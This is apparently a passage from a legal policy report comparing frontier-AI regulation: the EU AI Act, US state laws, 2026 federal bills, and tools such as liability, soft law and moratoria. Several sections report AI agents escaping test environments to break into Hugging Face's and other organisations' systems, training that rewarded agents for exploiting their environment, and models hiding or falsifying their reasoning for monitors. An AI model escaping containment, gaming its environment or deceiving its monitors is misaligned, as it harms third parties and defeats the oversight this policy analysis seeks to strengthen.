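Schwab and colleagues trace general-purpose AI as a legal concept to this Act. It defines such a model by its "significant generality" and its ability to perform many distinct tasks, so the definition doesn't depend on a particular technique. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations has systemic risk, but the provider can present evidence that it does not. That presumption can be contested, whereas in the American laws a model below the threshold falls outside the frontier rules.

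Providers have had these duties since August 2025, and on 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce them. It can demand documents, test models, and order providers to restrict or withdraw them. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models already on the market in August 2025, providers have until August 2027 to comply.

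Formal power may not be enough. Schwab and colleagues discuss Anton Leicht's argument that the Act has faltered because the EU keeps delaying parts of it and would find it politically hard to punish the leading developers, nearly all of which are American. The worry is serious, but the Commission can also use its powers to obtain information without fining anyone.

### What counts as a serious incident

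The July 2026 break-ins show how much can depend on one definition. The EU Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious damage to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

An agent that enters another company's servers and leaves without destroying anything may have caused none of these harms. A developer could also argue that the Act does not yet apply to a model it has only tested internally. On a broader reading, stealing personal data would breach a fundamental right, and the cost of repairing the servers would be harm to property. The EU's Code of Practice partly supports this reading, since it sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches that involve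 a model. But the Code cannot broaden the Act's definition.

A narrow definition of a reportable incident can help because a regulator that receives thousands of trivial reports may overlook an important one. Yet an agent that escapes its test environment harmlessly can reveal the same weakness as one that does great damage, and a report of the harmless escape would alert the regulator earlier. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison by Gomez and colleagues (2026), which found that neither the EU Act nor California's law requires developers to report near misses. Neither law has a way to combine related incidents that are too small to report separately.

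California's law uses a different concept, the "critical safety incident", but its definition also fits the July cases poorly. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. If a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, the developer must report it even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The July version of the FRONTIER Act removes the injury requirement, so any loss of control of a frontier model would be reportable. However, the bill does not define "loss of control", so the developer would make the first decision about what counts.

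### Other countries' statutes

Few of the rules that Schwab and colleagues found in twenty jurisdictions are binding. Three-quarters of the binding ones do not define general-purpose AI, so what they cover is often unclear. Most definitions appear in guidance and strategy documents, where mistakes matter least.

Many of these countries rely on existing institutions. Four in five of the bodies responsible for AI had mandates older than general-purpose AI, and companies often report incidents through channels designed for other laws. Prohibitions cover uses of a system almost four times as often as its capabilities. Wang and colleagues would generally approve of this focus on use, but it means that enforcement against the most dangerous capabilities can begin only after someone uses them.

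Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions have at least one provision in each of the study's four areas, which include risk assessment and incident reporting, but only five have more than one in every area. Wealth is not a good predictor of how ambitious a country's rules are. Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties for developers in the sample. They may find these duties hard to enforce because the developers are abroad, although a country with a large market can threaten to exclude a model.

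### California, New York and Illinois

American states have more influence because the leading developers are based in them or do a lot of business there. California's S.B. 53, in force since January 2026, applies some duties to anyone who trains a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and further duties to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. These larger developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and give the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law also protects whistleblowers and allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

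California leaves changes to the thresholds to its legislature, not an agency. Starting in 2027, a state department must review the definitions every year and recommend changes, but legislators must find time to decide on them.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law. The act takes effect in January 2027 and will give developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. California allows fifteen days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The act also creates an oversight office in New York's financial regulator.

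Illinois's S.B. 315 requires annual independent audits of frontier models, which the other two states had left out. ML Strategies, a government affairs firm, describes it as the first state law to do so. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists all three laws as enacted. The laws overlap enough that a developer can prepare one framework and adjust the reporting deadlines, which weakens the complaint that companies face a confusing patchwork, at least for frontier safety. None of the three requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model.

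### The federal drafts of 2026

Congress had not passed any frontier AI statute by early December 2026, but members had published several drafts that differ on the central questions.

| Proposal | Status | Who tests | Who can block a model | State law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June | Licensed private auditors | No emergency power; attorneys general can seek injunctions | Overrides laws on model development for three years |
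| FRONTIER Act, July version | Introduced in the House | Licensed private auditors | Commerce Secretary | Overrides rules on frontier transparency, audits and incident reports |
| FRONTIER Act, November revision | Sponsored by Trahan without Obernolte | Independent auditors | The government | Leaves stronger laws in place |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft, December | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce Secretary | Leaves stronger laws in place |
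| MONITOR Act | Introduced in the Senate | Independent auditors | Regulator, by refusing approval | Leaves stronger laws in place |
| Senate negotiators' draft | No text published by mid-September | In dispute | The government, subject to challenge in court | Overrides state AI laws |
| Anthropic's draft | Leaked in October; company promised changes | Evaluators who certify themselves | A federal court, at Commerce's request | Overrides frontier safety laws |

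Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American AI Act in June. It would have required large developers to hire auditors licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. The draft would also have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI and let it pay experts more than the normal civil service scale, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office.

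The sponsors reworked these parts over seven weeks of consultation, according to Capitol Releases, and introduced them in July as the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending in committee.

### Who tests

Private auditors can start sooner than a new government laboratory and may pay enough to attract specialists. But the company being audited chooses and pays the auditor, so the auditor has a reason to be lenient. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, an auditor must show that it is independent of the AI industry and can lose its licence if models it approved turn out to be inadequately protected. It must also tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours if it finds an imminent catastrophic risk.

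The bill weakens these incentives by making auditors immune from lawsuits over catastrophes. The only exception is for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. The immunity may help attract auditors to a market that barely exists, but a careless auditor would risk only its licence.

The auditor must also decide whether a developer's precautions are adequate to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. There is no agreed way to weigh faster medical research against a small chance of a thousand deaths, so two honest auditors could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

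Anthropic's draft, which *Politico* published on 16 October, would let evaluators certify themselves and would never allow Commerce to set standards for them. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) quotes the lawyer Charlie Bullock's prediction that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available". Hashim considers the draft's provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research better than FRONTIER's.

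The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external use, and would require the companies to meet government safety standards. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline on 19 November and a full draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. The Act's success will depend on whether the government can hire and keep people who understand the models as well as the developers do.

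*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls SAFE the strongest of the bills. The bill would let CAISI limit how fast a company's models improve and require meaningful human oversight of AI research, which would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated research. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, as in the July incidents. But most of its requirements would begin only after eighteen months, so if Congress passed the bill in March 2027, they would start in September 2028.

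### Who can block a model

The July version of the FRONTIER Act has the most detailed procedure for stopping a model. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, including cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. After that, the Secretary would need written findings to issue a final order, which would last 90 days and could be renewed with new findings.

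A developer could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. The developer could not challenge a provisional order in court, except to argue that the law itself is unconstitutional. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke one could go to prison for up to ten years.

The bill would also limit the president. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that Trump has taken control of model releases without explicit authority from Congress. Federal officials could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk only through this procedure. The Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic would have had to state reasons and include a plan for lifting the restrictions. Yet the limit applies only to actions based at least substantially on catastrophic risk, so an official might avoid it by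 giving another reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign army.

Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would have to petition a federal court to block a model, and the court would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would cause to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, cited by Hashim, objects that the draft does not require the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

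Under FRONTIER, an official can impose a brief restriction, and a court reviews any longer one. This seems better than asking a court to make the first decision about a fast-moving technical danger, which it is badly placed to do. But a company that lost access to its own models for eighteen days in June has good reason to want a judge involved, and 45 days without review is a long time for a company whose main product is off the market.

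The Senate talks have had a similar aim. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were working on a bill that would let the federal government block models, though companies could challenge those decisions in federal court. Their draft would also create a duty of care. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the Commerce Secretary might be able to demand proof that a developer is taking reasonable precautions, so the government could enforce the duty before an accident happened. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further and require approval before any advanced model is released.

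### What happens to state law

The sponsors' position on state law changed more than anything else during the year. The June draft would have overridden all state laws specifically about developing AI models for three years, but not laws about using them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the override would have covered a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, which has little to do with catastrophic risk. Opposition came from both parties. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, calling preemption a "non-starter".

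The July version covered fewer laws but had no expiry date. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) lists the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as the July version's targets. The version's text is less clear, because it bars states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers. A state could argue that duties already in force are not new, and a court might need years to decide.

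In September a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked Senate leaders for mandatory independent audits and a federal floor. By December, the SAFE, MONITOR and revised FRONTIER bills all left stronger state laws in place, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift. Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican who is one of SAFE's sponsors, says it leaves room for her state's safeguards (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

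A floor is the safer choice while Congress is still learning, because states can still act if a dangerous model falls outside a federal threshold. A ceiling would be easier to justify if the federal law had strong standards and an agency able to update them. Anthropic's draft would have combined a ceiling with rules that only Congress could change. After the criticism, the company's head of federal affairs said the draft's wording on state law was "not precise enough" and would change.

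None of these bills is close to becoming law. Obernolte has not formally joined Trahan's revised bill, so SAFE is the only one of the three newest bills with a sponsor from each party. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed will lapse. Sponsors will then have to reintroduce their bills in a Congress controlled by Democrats, but a bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

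## Choosing and combining the tools for frontier AI

If Congress passes none of these bills, existing law will still govern frontier AI in most of the United States. Much of that law lets a company build and use a model until someone shows it has caused harm. Lawmakers have to decide whether to keep that default before they choose among courts, agencies, soft law, moratoria and statutes.

### Who carries the burden

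Crootof and Ard call this the permissive approach, which presumes against new rules until someone identifies specific harms that are serious and likely enough. A precautionary approach reverses the presumption, so people who want to use a technology must justify using it. American drug law takes this approach by requiring a company to produce evidence that a new drug is safe before selling it. Lawmakers cannot avoid the choice by ordering a study, because the law will either allow or forbid use of the technology while the study is under way.

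The permissive approach can spare lawmakers a lot of wasted work. In the late 1960s and 1970s, international lawyers expected that governments would soon be able to control the weather, and some proposed entirely new treaty systems for a technology that never arrived.

But the same approach favours well-organised industries. The health risks of leaded petrol were apparent in the 1920s, yet industry lobbyists held off regulation for more than fifty years. The companies had much more at stake than any one person who breathed the fumes. Congress moved much faster on deepfakes, whose most likely victims included politicians. About a year after the public first heard of deepfakes, Congress required the director of national intelligence to warn its intelligence committees about foreign ones aimed at American elections.

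Excessive caution is also easier to correct than excessive leniency. When officials wrongly treat a safe technology as dangerous, the companies losing money have the motive and the means to prove them wrong, but the victims of a dangerous technology treated as safe may be scattered and may not know what harmed them. This is a good reason to lean towards precaution with frontier AI, because its developers are few and rich. Excessive caution can still go uncorrected, however. American regulators have been cautious about irradiating food, which may have allowed many deaths from bacterial infection, and the people whom irradiation would have saved never knew to complain.

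Neither the permissive nor the precautionary approach is tied to a particular legal tool. Section 230 was a new statute, but it made the law on online services more permissive. A military lawyer could take a precautionary approach without new law by reading the old ban on indiscriminate weapons to cover an autonomous weapon that cannot tell soldiers from civilians. Crootof and Ard think that serious or irreversible threats justify precaution.

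### Five tests for a harm

One model can cause several kinds of harm, so it makes more sense to assess each harm separately than to classify the model. A lawmaker can start by asking whether a harm is known or only conceivable. Courts can deal with a known harm because somebody has suffered it and can describe it to a judge. Nobody can claim damages for a harm that has not happened, so preventing it usually falls to legislatures, agencies or the companies themselves.

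It also matters whether anyone can undo the harm. A court can make a company pay for a ruined server, but it cannot recall model weights once others have copied them.

A victim must then be able to trace the harm to someone. In July, Hugging Face knew that an AI agent system had broken in, and it later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. But it did not know which model was behind them, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI's staff found the evidence in their own logs on the weekend of 18 July and told Hugging Face on 20 July. Lowenstein Sandler's *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents* says OpenAI discovered the agent's reported escape roughly ten days after it happened. If OpenAI had kept poorer logs or stayed silent, Hugging Face might never have known whom to sue.

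Tracing the harm to a company achieves little if the company cannot pay for it. In the earlier example of a $1 trillion disaster, the threat of damages covered only 5% of the expected harm. Finally, the harm may cross borders, so that one country's courts and regulators control only part of the response. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) advises organisations hit by an agent to expect several overlapping reporting deadlines.

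A bad result on one test often has a fairly cheap remedy. A duty to keep logs makes harm easier to trace, and compulsory insurance allows more of it to be compensated. The case for precaution is clearest when a harm is both irreversible and too large for the company to pay for, because better rules on damages will not be enough.

### Known risks and unknown ones

*Who Should Regulate Disruptive Technology?* (2019) proposes a simpler rule that courts regulate risky technologies and legislatures regulate uncertain ones. A technology is risky in this sense if people know what kind of harm it can do but not how often, and uncertain if nobody can foresee the kind of harm. For example, when the Curies discovered radium in 1898, no regulator could have calculated the odds of a nuclear bomb.

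The argument depends on the cost of information. Suppose carmakers adopt a cheaper engine that occasionally explodes. Injured drivers sue, and their lawsuits give judges details of the causes and damage that a legislature would have to pay investigators to collect. Courts are worse at obtaining forecasts. A person suing a tobacco company for £50,000 will not spend £100,000 on a study of how cigarette prices affect lung cancer, even if the study would save many lives, but a legislature can commission it. Where no forecast is possible, the decision depends on how much uncertainty a society will tolerate. The paper treats that as a matter of preference, which elected politicians are better placed to settle than judges.

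They class self-driving cars as risky, because everyone knows that cars crash. They would have courts make the first rules and legislatures take over once the rules become numerous enough to overlap. Early car law developed similarly. Courts first expected motorists to look and listen at railway crossings, as horsemen did, and later required them to stop as well. Legislatures then set speed limits. The authors class 3D printers as uncertain, because a printer can make anything from ceramics to guns, and would regulate them by statute from the start.

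This reasoning suits cars better than general-purpose AI. Litigants inform a judge only if their case goes far enough, and the settlements by Character Technologies and Anthropic ended two of the most informative AI cases early. Solow-Niederman agrees that lawsuits can bring hidden harms to policymakers' attention. But she points out that similar suits over generative AI are concentrated in a few districts, where one judge might face three nearly identical class actions against a local company. That judge would hear mostly from one kind of plaintiff.

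Legislatures do not reliably take up the uncertain cases either. On this theory, a legislature that considers a technology merely risky can leave it to the courts by doing nothing. But a legislature may also do nothing because it is deadlocked. Congress has done nothing binding about frontier AI, and it would be odd to conclude that its members consider the danger familiar. The authors concede that lawmakers will sometimes misclassify a technology, but reply, without giving evidence, that an imperfect guide should still produce fewer errors than none.

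The distinction still helps lawmakers sort harms, as long as they also ask who could pay for the damage. An attack on a power grid is a known risk, but a severe attack could cost more than any developer is worth.

### How a precedent steers the choice of tool

Lawmakers also reason from past technologies, and their choice of comparison tends to lead them to a particular tool. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, compares generative AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer chose these four mainly because influential people already wanted to borrow from how governments and scientists had handled them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had suggested an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Others wanted the openness of the early internet, or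 a pause like the one on recombinant DNA research.

Each approach depended on particular conditions. Only ten countries have ever acquired nuclear weapons, and South Africa gave them up, although President Kennedy predicted that as many as 25 might have them by the 1970s. Inspectors could monitor physical things such as fissile material, and governments broadly agreed about the danger. Engineers could largely govern the internet through their own standards because its early developers saw little threat to human life.

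The DNA researchers of 1974 were a small group who disagreed mainly about safety. By 2018, when a Chinese scientist said he had created the first gene-edited babies, the field was larger, the dispute was also about ethics, and leading scientists disagreed over whether to call for another moratorium.

American export controls on strong encryption probably limited its spread, but determined users obtained it anyway, and there is some evidence that American software companies lost business to foreign rivals. The controls also led engineers to build deliberately weak "export-grade" options into technical standards, and researchers were still finding related security flaws in 2023. In June 2026, an official who compared Anthropic's models to encryption would have hesitated before using export controls on them, but one who compared them to uranium might not have.

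Vermeer concludes that no single precedent fits AI. He suggests that nuclear-style controls might suit AI that is dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on equipment that inspectors can monitor. Governments could leave harmless AI largely to private standards. For AI that is dangerous but easy to build, he prefers cooperation between researchers and trusted public bodies, as in genetic engineering.

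The same abilities may move from the first group to the last within a few years. If the computation needed halved every year, as in the earlier example, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take about 300 in five years. Chip controls would delay the spread of a dangerous ability, but governments would have to use that time to prepare for cheaper models with the same ability.

### A chatbot that injures a user

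Megan Garcia's son killed himself after months of conversations with chatbots. This kind of harm is already known. Nothing can reverse it for the family, but each case gives courts a chance to improve the rule before the next one. The conversation records show what the product did and which company ran it. A large developer can pay one family's damages, and the family can usually sue where it lives.

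Courts can therefore lead here by applying the ordinary duty of care. A permissive default is reasonable for adults, but less so for children, who can't easily protect themselves or lobby. A legislature could require safeguards for children in advance. A compute threshold would do little in such a law, because a small model can also encourage a child to do something dangerous.

If companies keep settling lawsuits before an appeals court can rule, legislators could decide the narrow question of whether a chatbot is a product, as the New Jersey bill would.

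### An agent that enters a third party's systems

An AI agent may break into the systems of people who have had no dealings with its developer. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) recounts how Anthropic's models entered the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Owners can repair their servers after a break-in, but nobody can make the intruder's operator forget stolen data.

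Until recently this harm was mostly hypothetical, but plaintiffs can now point to earlier incidents and to OpenAI's own account. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, an internal team saw models reaching the open internet from their test environment in late May, and an alert in June did not stop the evaluation. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. A civil court can decide whether a careful company would have stopped the evaluation.

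Criminal courts have more difficulty, and not only in America. HSF Kramer explains that Britain's Computer Misuse Act applies to a person who intends to access a program or data and knows that the access is unauthorised. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* asks whether it should be an offence to release a harmful system negligently or recklessly. Such an offence would need careful wording, because OpenAI had not released all the models involved in the intrusion.

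Liability, preferably strict liability, should be the main tool in these cases too, but it needs a supporting statute that makes developers keep records and report break-ins. Such a reporting duty can easily exclude incidents it should cover. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the AI Kill Switch Act would make developers report events such as ten deaths, $100 million in damage or a loss of control, but only if they occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The July break-ins happened during tests, so the duty would not cover them. The draft Act is dated three days before Hugging Face announced its breach, which may explain the omission.

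### A dangerous model that nobody sells

Many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe that their companies' strongest internal models can be released safely, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which draws on more than two dozen sources. Staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some want to stop training new ones. Some see a compromise in keeping the models internal but selling products that draw on them.

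Keeping a model inside the company protects the public from customers who would misuse it, but not from the model itself. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) points out that OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face break-in found that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, also wants safeguards to cover risky uses out of public view.

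This case does worst on the five tests. Break-ins are a known harm, but the employees also fear an unprecedented loss of control, which might be impossible to reverse or compensate. There may be no customer to complain and no outside witness. According to Mills's sources, the most advanced models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for monitors, so even the developer may struggle to establish what happened. A court can do little until a disaster has happened, and by then there might be no defendant able to pay damages.

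Rules that apply only once a company sells a model give it a reason to keep the model for internal use. It is unclear whether the EU AI Act has this weakness. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) examines four readings under which the Act would cover internal use, along with arguments against them. Andrš warns companies not to assume that a model is exempt because it stays in-house. That is sensible advice for a model that staff use every day to write code, which looks more like deployment than research. A clear provision on internal use would still be better than years of argument.

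*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a compulsory wait before developers use a new model internally, starting at ten days and possibly rising to ninety. The developer would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights, and could then use that version only for safety testing until the wait ended. Training could continue, because a rule that stopped it would encourage developers to submit fewer versions for testing. The auditor could allow earlier use in an emergency, for example if a newly corrected model were needed to counter a harmful one.

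The wait would give testers time that they might otherwise lose to commercial pressure. It would not have prevented the July break-ins, because the agents escaped during tests, which the proposal allows from the first day. A statute would also need rules for containing tests, and inspectors to check that companies follow them. The wait would also delay valuable work done with internal models. An Anthropic mathematician proved the Riemann hypothesis with an unreleased version of Claude, although ten more days would have mattered little for a problem that had been open for over 150 years.

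The default for frontier AI should be precautionary. Voluntary commitments can cover internal testing while a statute is pending, but only binding duties that begin before release would give outsiders a right to inspect. California already requires some disclosure about internal use. The July version of FRONTIER and the SAFE draft would let officials restrict that use.

### The five tools compared

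Experience with earlier technologies and with AI so far suggests the following comparison. The speeds are examples, and a determined government can sometimes act faster.

| Tool | Speed | Information needed | Reversibility | Enforcement | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analogy in court | Months for an urgent order; often years for a final ruling | Facts of one dispute, mostly from the parties | Later courts can narrow or overrule it, sometimes after decades | Damages and court orders | The parties settle, or the technology changes before the ruling |
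| Agency powers | Days under export controls; often years for an ordinary rule | Technical evidence and a clear legal basis | An agency can withdraw a letter quickly, but repealing a rule takes longer | Fines, licences or recalls, if a statute allows them | A court finds that the agency lacked the power |
| Soft law | Weeks or months | Rough agreement on good practice | Easy to improve and easy to weaken | Reputation, contracts and some lawsuits | Companies drop a promise once it becomes expensive |
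| Moratorium | Immediate once the parties agree or a law takes effect | A clear definition of the activity and of what ends the pause | Depends on the end date and the voting rules | Peer pressure, funding conditions or criminal penalties | Nobody does the work for which the pause was meant to provide time |
| Statute | From weeks to more than a decade | A forecast of the harm and a definition that will last | Usually needs a new majority, unless the law expires or an agency can update it | Any penalty or power the constitution allows | The definition misses the harm or goes out of date |

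Speed alone is a poor basis for choosing a tool. Export controls are the fastest binding tool in the table, but the June letter to Anthropic rested on doubtful legal authority and did not address how a developer should contain a model. Soft law is nearly as fast and could have covered containment, but a company can abandon it.

### Sequences and warning signs

Governments have often had to use several tools in turn. Federal guidelines followed the pause on recombinant DNA research, and a wiretapping statute followed the Supreme Court's ruling in *Katz*.

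For frontier AI, a sensible sequence would begin by requiring companies to keep records and report incidents, including near misses. Plaintiffs need records to prove carelessness, and agencies and legislators need reports to write rules that fit. These requirements would also be a relatively small burden if the danger turned out to be small. But a company will want to report as little as possible if victims can use its reports against it in court. A statute could keep the reports out of evidence but leave the underlying logs available to plaintiffs.

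Companies can draft the details of such duties through soft law. Binding rules should follow when companies weaken their promises in order to keep up with rivals, or when outsiders cannot tell whether companies have kept their promises. Both have already happened with frontier AI. Lawsuits should continue alongside the new rules, because lawsuits compensate people whom no regulator protected. Legislators should step in if the important cases keep settling, or if plausible losses exceed what any defendant could pay.

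Another warning sign is an agency that relies on increasingly strained readings of an old statute. Congress should then either explicitly grant the power the agency claims or deny it. Failures of a new statute can be harder to notice. If journalists keep uncovering incidents that developers did not report, the definition of a reportable incident is probably too narrow or the penalty for not reporting too small. A compute threshold needs revision once models below it can do what models above it could do when the law passed.

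This sequence assumes there is time for each step, which may not be true of a dangerous internal model. Congress could therefore enact the later steps in advance, to take effect if specific events occur. For example, if independent evaluators found that a developer could not contain a model, the developer would have to stop using it until the evaluators had checked the fix. Such a suspension covers one company and has a clear end, so it is much easier to administer than an industry-wide pause. But the company would have a strong reason to hide bad results, so inspectors would need direct access to its tests, and employees who report problems would need protection.

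Regulators should also be able to reverse the sequence, as the National Institutes of Health did when it relaxed its DNA guidelines. AI developers would have more reason to share their test results if good results could lighten their duties.
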